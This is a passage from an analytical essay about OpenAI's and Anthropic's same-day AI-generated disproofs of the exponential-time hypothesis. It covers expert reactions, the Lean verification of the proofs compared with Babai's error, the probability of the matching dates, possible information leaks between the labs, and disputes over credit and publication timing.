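Their role in judging Anthropic's paper is less formal. The open letter is only about OpenAI's proof, and they wrote it before OpenAI's release, which came hours or more before Anthropic published anything. But the Lean checks on their site cover both labs' proofs, and Williams has looked at both arguments closely enough to call a piece of each "radically novel". They are evidently examining Anthropic's proof to some extent, though they have not agreed to review it. If the meeting takes place, it would make sense to discuss the two proofs together, because an expert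 who understood one could more easily judge whether the other rests on the same idea.

### What the experts have said

On 28 October, Fortnow became the first well-known complexity theorist to accept the result in a widely read post. He wrote on Computational Complexity that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". He was judging the evidence as a whole, which by then included two proofs from rival companies, a version of each that Lean had accepted, and separate accounts by O'Donnell and Kintali.

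Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, who had no part in the work, told *Science*, "Clearly this is a major breakthrough." In 2010, Dell helped introduce a counting version of ETH, about the difficulty of #3-SAT. That hypothesis is weaker than ETH, so it might have remained true if the new algorithms only decided whether a solution exists. Both algorithms count solutions, however, so it is also false.

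Impagliazzo was more reserved in the same magazine, saying, "As far as I'm concerned, this is not 100% certain." Attachment to his own hypothesis probably doesn't explain his caution, since in 2012 he had given ETH and SETH only about an even chance of being true. He had also barely begun reviewing the proof, so it was too early for him to declare the matter closed. His statement is consistent with almost any level of confidence below certainty, and he did not point to a specific problem in the proof.

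Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a different complaint. According to Novaknown, he told *Scientific American* that nobody "understands these papers" and can judge whether they are right. Bauerschmidt works on probability and mathematical physics, so he was presumably describing the general situation rather than his own failed attempt to read the proofs. His description was probably close to true in the first days, at least for anyone outside the two companies.

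Both magazine articles appeared between 26 October and 28 November, and the shorter proofs have since weakened Bauerschmidt's point. Writing an exposition of an argument requires understanding a good part of it, and Mazor and Pass had to understand at least their own argument. There may still be no outsider who has mastered every page of either lab's paper, but someone who doubts the result can now read 18 pages by two named researchers, who can answer questions about it.

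Novaknown's statement that "no person has confirmed either proof" needs the same qualification. It appeared about a day before Cook's post on Mazor and Pass, and it concerns the two original papers. If Mazor and Pass's proof is correct, ETH is false even if both labs' papers contain mistakes.

The shorter proofs would be weaker evidence if they repeated an error from the originals. An exposition could do this because its author starts from the original argument, but an alternative proof is much less likely to. Mazor and Pass used a model from OpenAI, which might make the same mistakes as the model that wrote OpenAI's proof, but they say the main ideas are theirs, and a mistake is easier to spot in 18 pages than in 67. Lean has also checked both original arguments step by step. Impagliazzo's doubt is reasonable for a reviewer, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep treating ETH as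 an open question.

### Babai's error and what Lean changes

People who argue for waiting usually cite the case of László Babai of the University of Chicago. In November 2015 he announced a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. His proof gave a quasipolynomial running time, $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$, which is only a little slower than polynomial and a large improvement on the previous record of roughly $2^{\sqrt{n \log n}}$. Experts were enthusiastic. Fourteen months later Harald Helfgott found a serious error while preparing a lecture on the proof.

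The algorithm still gave correct answers, but one recursive call was less efficient than Babai had claimed in his running-time analysis. On 4 January 2017 he withdrew the quasipolynomial bound and gave a weaker one, still far better than the old record. Five days later he announced that he had replaced the inefficient call and restored the original bound.

This is the kind of mistake that one should fear most in a disproof of ETH, which is also a claim about the running time of a recursive algorithm. And ETH leaves less room for error. Suppose that in Claude's algorithm each round had a fixed overhead of 0.01 that everyone had overlooked. In place of a cost that vanishes as the number of tables grows, the recursion would then be

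$$e_{\text{next}} = \frac{e}{\sqrt{2}} + 0.01.$$

After many rounds, $e$ would settle at $0.01/(1 - 1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.034. On formulas with $14n$ shared bits, the running time would be about $2^{0.48n}$, which is slower than PPSZ. Overlooking an extra 0.01 per round would therefore invalidate the refutation of ETH, whereas a weaker form of Babai's result held despite his mistake.

A person reading dozens of pages of estimates could easily miss a term of that size. A Lean check would catch it, because the running time is part of the theorem and the proof has to account for every step the machine takes. If Babai had written his proof in Lean, he would have got stuck at the faulty recursive call and found the problem before his announcement. The 14 months indicate how long an error can survive in a proof that only people have checked, so they are a poor guide to how long one should wait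 after a Lean check.

OpenAI's October results give some idea of how quickly people find errors in AI proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems on which OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Together these make up nearly 5% of the total, though Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

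None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such failures. If Lean checks made no difference, all three would come from the 58% of papers without a check about one time in five. The three also shared one sign error, so they are not independent cases. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that Lean rejects any step that does not follow logically.

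Human reviewers still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Szeider could do this for OpenAI's statement without judging the proof, because a reader has to understand only the definitions. Babai's readers, however, had to follow his whole argument of more than 80 pages to be sure of his theorem.

Helfgott found Babai's error because he was trying to explain the proof to other people. O'Donnell's exposition and the planned meeting may reveal errors in the labs' papers in the same way. But anyone who finds a faulty lemma can look up the corresponding step in the Lean files and see how the formal proof avoids the error. Helfgott had only the paper, so he had to wait for Babai to find a repair.

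## What two discoveries on the same day show about the labs' capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both date their model's disproof of ETH to 16 October. The most likely explanation is that each lab had a strong enough model by early autumn, each had good reason to work on ETH in the same few weeks, and the matching dates were a coincidence. News passing between the labs is less likely, but it is worth investigating because rumours had set off another such project about six weeks earlier.

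### How surprising the matching date is

Suppose each lab finds the result on a random day in a window of $W$ days, independently of the other. There are $W^2$ equally likely pairs of dates, and in $W$ of them the dates are the same, so the chance of a match is $1/W$. Dates a day or three apart would also have struck people as odd. The chance that they differ by at most $d$ days is

$$\frac{(2d+1)W - d(d+1)}{W^2}.$$

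| Window $W$ | Same day | At most one day apart | At most three days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10% | 28% | 58% |
| 30 days | 3.3% | 9.8% | 22% |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 365 days | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The window should cover only the time when both labs had a capable model and were using it on problems like this. ETH stood for about 10,000 days, but for nearly all of them no model could have refuted it. A window of 30 to 90 days seems reasonable, which makes the chance of both discoveries falling on the same day between 1 and 3%.

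This calculation treats all days as equally likely, which gives the lowest possible chance of a match if each day's probability is the same for both labs. A shared trigger would raise that chance. If each lab had a 50% chance of succeeding within three days of the trigger, and otherwise succeeded on a random day in the following 27, the dates would match 9% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that somebody picked ETH in advance, but people noticed this match because it happened. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before its release of 6 October and claimed full or partial solutions to 372, or 9.3%. Suppose Anthropic had run an equally good model over the same list. Even if the two models' successes were independent, both would have solved about $4{,}000 \times 0.093^2$, or 35, of the problems. If the solution dates were spread over 30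 days, we would expect about one same-day match.

Most of those problems are obscure, and few people would have noticed a match on one of them. But OpenAI's solutions included 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. The same calculation gives 16 problems solved by both labs and about a 40% chance of at least one same-day match. Anthropic has not said that it worked through such a list, so these figures show only that luck is a reasonable explanation for the same-day discoveries if both labs were working through many famous problems.

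The dates are somewhat imprecise, because a discovery can reasonably be dated to more than one moment. Anthropic gives the day its model found the "core algorithm", while OpenAI gives the day its model had a proof.

### Similar models and long lists of problems

Both labs were already exceptionally strong in theoretical computer science before 16 October. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) highlights three results from OpenAI's 6 October release. One is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another shows that algorithms with very little memory never need random choices. The third is a way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ steps. Lance Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, the field had advanced more in a day than in the previous thirty years.

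Anthropic's main result in this field had appeared a day earlier, on 5 October. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the standard hypotheses about two problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM), and computing the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams credits the original proof to an internal Anthropic model. She and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

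Similar ability explains why both labs could refute ETH in the same season, but not why they did so on the same day. This explanation could be tested by giving older models the ETH problem with the same prompt and budget. OpenAI ran a similar test in May 2026, after its model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, and measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computing (OpenAI, 2026). If the success rate on ETH rose from zero between the summer and autumn models at both labs, similar ability would explain most of the coincidence. If the spring models could already refute ETH, it would be unclear why nobody had tried.

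OpenAI does run its models on lists of problems. Its May result came from running a general-purpose model on a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by October the collection had grown to thousands of problems. OpenAI keeps its ETH proof in the same public repository as the October results, where the proof's Lean notes are numbered 378. The first release had 372 problems, which suggests that the ETH proof came from the same programme or a continuation of it.

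There is less evidence of this for Anthropic. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that began when an employee set Claude an "unreasonable challenge". An employee with a favourite problem could have started the ETH run the same way. Either way, Anthropic was trying unreleased models on the most famous open problems by August, and ETH would be near the top of any list of open problems in its field.

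The labs could settle this by publishing their lists with the date of every run, including failures. If ETH was among OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the model apparently failed to solve it before 6 October and succeeded ten days later. The reason could be a better model, a longer run or just another try.

### What the literature had put within reach

Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper may also explain why both labs turned to ETH in October. Fine-grained complexity, the study of exact running times, had relied mainly on SETH and the two hypotheses they refuted. After those refutations, SETH and ETH were the obvious next targets. Both models found their disproofs 11 days later.

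The paper weakened the main argument for believing ETH, which was that many skilled people had failed to refute it. The same had been true of the other two hypotheses. But the paper gave no method for attacking ETH, because nobody knows how to turn a faster algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths into one for 3-SAT. Neither lab has said that the paper influenced its choice of problem. The prompts could show whether it did, for instance by mentioning 3SUM.

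Other recent work made Claude's approach easier to find. In 2024 Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that two well-known conjectures could not both be true. One is about tensor rank. The other is that no algorithm solves Set Cover, the problem of covering $n$ items with as few of the given sets as possible, much faster than in $2^n$ steps. Tensors were therefore already a possible way to disprove hypotheses like ETH. In 2026 Kaski and six colleagues followed this with a paper on tensors that have many dimensions, the kind Claude's algorithm uses. Anthropic cites both papers.

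The tensor papers help to explain Claude's proof, but they would be much less useful for OpenAI's, which seems to go through polynomial equations. The literature may have offered two separate routes. It had also been public for months or years, so it can't explain why both labs made their discoveries on the same day.

In September, two teams working on fluid equations announced results 12 hours apart, and both had relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba, according to Quanta Magazine. Comparing the reference lists of the two ETH papers would be a good first check for a similar shared source. A stronger test would be to rerun each model without access to the recent papers and see whether it still finds a disproof.

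### Whether news passed between the labs

In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI said it had started work on 1 September after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of these problems. It then ran its new model on the remaining ones, with about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes at a cost of millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and added, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

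According to OpenAI, the rumour contained no mathematics. It was useful because it suggested that such problems were within reach. A rumour that ETH was false would have been even more useful, because most researchers believed the hypothesis and a model could easily have used all its compute trying to prove it. Someone who heard the rumour would know to look for a disproof. The two papers use different arguments, which makes copying unlikely, but one would also expect different arguments if only the answer had leaked.

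News of a finished disproof could have prompted the second one only if it reached the other lab and led to a disproof on the same day. That is barely possible. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of computing and between 1 and 20 million tokens, so Claude's 14 million tokens could also have taken a few hours. An earlier rumour that one lab had started on ETH, or had made partial progress, is easier to imagine. Nobody has reported that such news or such a rumour reached either lab.

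If a rumour would lead to a same-day match half the time, and a match would happen one time in 30 without one, then the matching date multiplies the odds of a rumour by 15. A reader who had put the chance of a rumour at 2% should raise it to about 23%. That is a reason to ask for the records, but independent discovery is still much more likely. The increase should be smaller if both labs were working on many famous problems, because a match would then be less surprising.

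Ideas can also reach a lab through people's use of its products. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI denied accessing the specific user data of two mathematicians working on related problems, but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. For this to have happened with ETH, somebody would have had to work on a subexponential algorithm with one lab's tools before 16 October, and very few people were looking for such an algorithm.

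In its provenance statement, Anthropic says the two discoveries happened "independently and concurrently". It can know that its own staff had no help from OpenAI, but it can't confirm OpenAI's independence in the same way.

The date of 16 October for Claude's disproof depends on Anthropic's own records, whereas three outside experts had seen OpenAI's result before OpenAI announced it. Still, it is hard to believe that Claude found its disproof only after that announcement. Anthropic would have had to obtain a different algorithm, a paper with 92 references and a complete Lean proof with a sharper bound than OpenAI's in the seven and a half hours between OpenAI's post and its own listing. OpenAI's own Lean check was finished the day after its model found the proof. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the time-stamped log of the run.

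### Other discoveries that came in pairs

| Result | Found by | Time between announcements | Known connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | OpenAI's model, later Claude Mythos | not same-day | OpenAI's disproof was already public |
| Unclonable encryption | two human teams with the same OpenAI model | 3 hours | both had heard the question in the same month |
| Fluid equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, then OpenAI | 12 hours | rumours, contact before release, the same earlier work |
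| ETH | OpenAI, then Anthropic | under 8 hours | Anthropic knew of OpenAI's announcement |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | same day | none reported |

The encryption case is the best documented. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that the MIT student Seyoon Ragavan and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted separate papers three hours apart in July 2026. Both papers showed how to encrypt a message efficiently so that nobody can split the encrypted version into two usable copies. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. He and Sahai both heard it raised again at the Simons Institute in Berkeley that month, and both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

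The teams worked differently. Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA in which AI models propose solutions and criticise them. Neither team knew what the other was doing, but the new model and the talk were enough to bring their discoveries close together. Ananth said that when an open problem comes up now, researchers start by checking whether GPT can solve it. When researchers respond to a question that quickly, they will often find answers at about the same time.

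The ETH discoveries involved two models from rival companies. We know of no single talk that could have prompted both, but the refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses could have.

The unit-distance problem is a weaker comparison. The task is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured in effect that square grids were close to the best possible, and most mathematicians agreed until OpenAI's model disproved it. A version of Claude called Mythos later disproved it too, often by a different route, but by then everyone knew that the conjecture was false. Developments Today's *Another claimed AI math breakthrough arrives fast* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called Anthropic's result "a bit worse" but said that Mythos had found OpenAI's solution as well. Mythos's success shows that it could find a disproof, but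 not whether Anthropic would have looked for one without OpenAI's result.

VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, is closer to ETH and had been open since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November, four weeks after the ETH papers. Both labs therefore settled two central problems in one field within about a month, which would be a strange coincidence if one lab were far ahead or if they chose their problems at random. The shared release date is less informative, because one lab's announcement may have prompted the other's.

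### What can be inferred about the models

By mid-October, both companies had unreleased models that could settle central open problems. This conclusion does not depend on the exact dates. It would still hold if one lab had heard a rumour that ETH was false, since knowing that is still a long way from having an algorithm. The results of 5 and 6 October also support it.

Neither lab has a clear lead on ETH. Both papers give the same running time, and both companies give the same date of discovery. OpenAI announced first, by less than a day. Anthropic's Lean proof has the sharper bound, while OpenAI's algorithm provably needs little memory. Any ranking of the models based on these results would depend on which of these small differences matters most.

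OpenAI has published many more results in theoretical computer science as a whole, but Anthropic was first to release a proof of VP ≠ VNP and had already refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses. The number of published results depends on each company's release policy as well as its ability, and Anthropic may have solved other problems without publishing the solutions.

We cannot tell from the ETH result how often either model succeeds. Fortnow summarised OpenAI's success rate on another set of problems as under 10%, and it is lower if we count only full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, which is about 234, or roughly 6% of the 4,000. OpenAI had given a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are included. Anthropic has given no comparable figure.

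The labs' relative costs are equally uncertain. Claude used 14 million tokens, which is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's October results. They estimated that those results cost very roughly \$100 to \$1,000 each. If OpenAI's ETH proof came from an ordinary run like these, the two labs may have spent similar amounts. But OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and a comparable effort on ETH would have cost thousands of times as much as an ordinary run.

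The two proofs also show little about the labs' capabilities outside mathematics. In its May announcement, OpenAI argued that the skill of holding a long argument together would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That may well be right, but proofs about 3-SAT do not test it. A model that is often wrong is unusually easy to use in mathematics, because Lean can reject the failures. If a model gives 100 answers and nine are correct, a mathematician with complete Lean proofs for those nine has nine theorems. If it proposes 100 treatments and nine work, a doctor has to run trials of all 100 to find them. Scientific American suggests that AI companies have fixated on mathematics partly because its objectivity suits their aim of building superhuman intelligence. That objectivity also makes success in mathematics a poor guide to performance in fields where nobody can check an answer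 quickly.

### Credit and the race to announce

When two people make the same discovery independently, mathematicians usually credit both, and this seems right for ETH. OpenAI published first, but a lead of under eight hours isn't evidence of who had the idea first, particularly when both labs had spent ten days preparing their papers. Priority also matters less than usual for careers, because each company listed itself as the author.

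Credit matters to the people whose earlier work the models used. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Melanie Wood, who said she and her colleagues recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited" in the unit-distance proof. She said a human who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. The long reference list in Anthropic's ETH paper is a good sign. Two proofs and several simplifications are in circulation, so a missing citation can easily spread from one paper to the next.

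Anthropic's timing is open to criticism because the release seems planned more to compete with OpenAI than to benefit readers. Anthropic held its result for ten days, then published it on the night of OpenAI's announcement, with no outside reviewers and with the paper labeled as only partly understood by people.

Publishing that night was probably still the right choice. Once OpenAI's paper was public, every day that Anthropic waited would have made its claim of independence harder to believe. A disproof that appeared in December, after months of outside review, would have looked like a variation on OpenAI's. Withholding the paper entirely would have deprived researchers of a second argument and a second Lean proof, which are worth having whatever Anthropic's motives were. It would have been better, though, if Anthropic had shown the paper to a few specialists during the preceding ten days.

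The dispute over fluid equations had shown how unpleasant the alternatives could become. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the ETH result. OpenAI says it offered to release its result at the same time as theirs and to acknowledge in a joint announcement that they had been first. Gizmodo reports that Buckmaster described the contact as hardball by a company that did not want to be scooped. According to Axios, he also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. On the morning of the announcement, Buckmaster wrote that he hoped the labs would set "the petty posturing aside".

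After that, neither company had much reason to tell the other about an unpublished disproof of ETH. But if the labs had shared their results on 17 October, they could have released both papers together and had the same specialists review them.

A lab could protect its priority without publishing early by posting a cryptographic hash of the proof, a short string computed from the file, on the day of the discovery. Nobody could work out the proof from the string, but once the lab released the file, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the file had existed on that date. If both labs had done this on 16 October, nobody would have to take their dates on trust, and Anthropic would have had less reason to hurry. Checking that the labs worked independently would still require the prompts and logs.

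Outside the companies, being first may already matter less. Quanta Magazine described an emerging competition to find the shortest and simplest version of an AI proof, replacing the old races to prove a result first. Quanta was responding to simplified proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, but the shorter refutations of ETH also fit its description.
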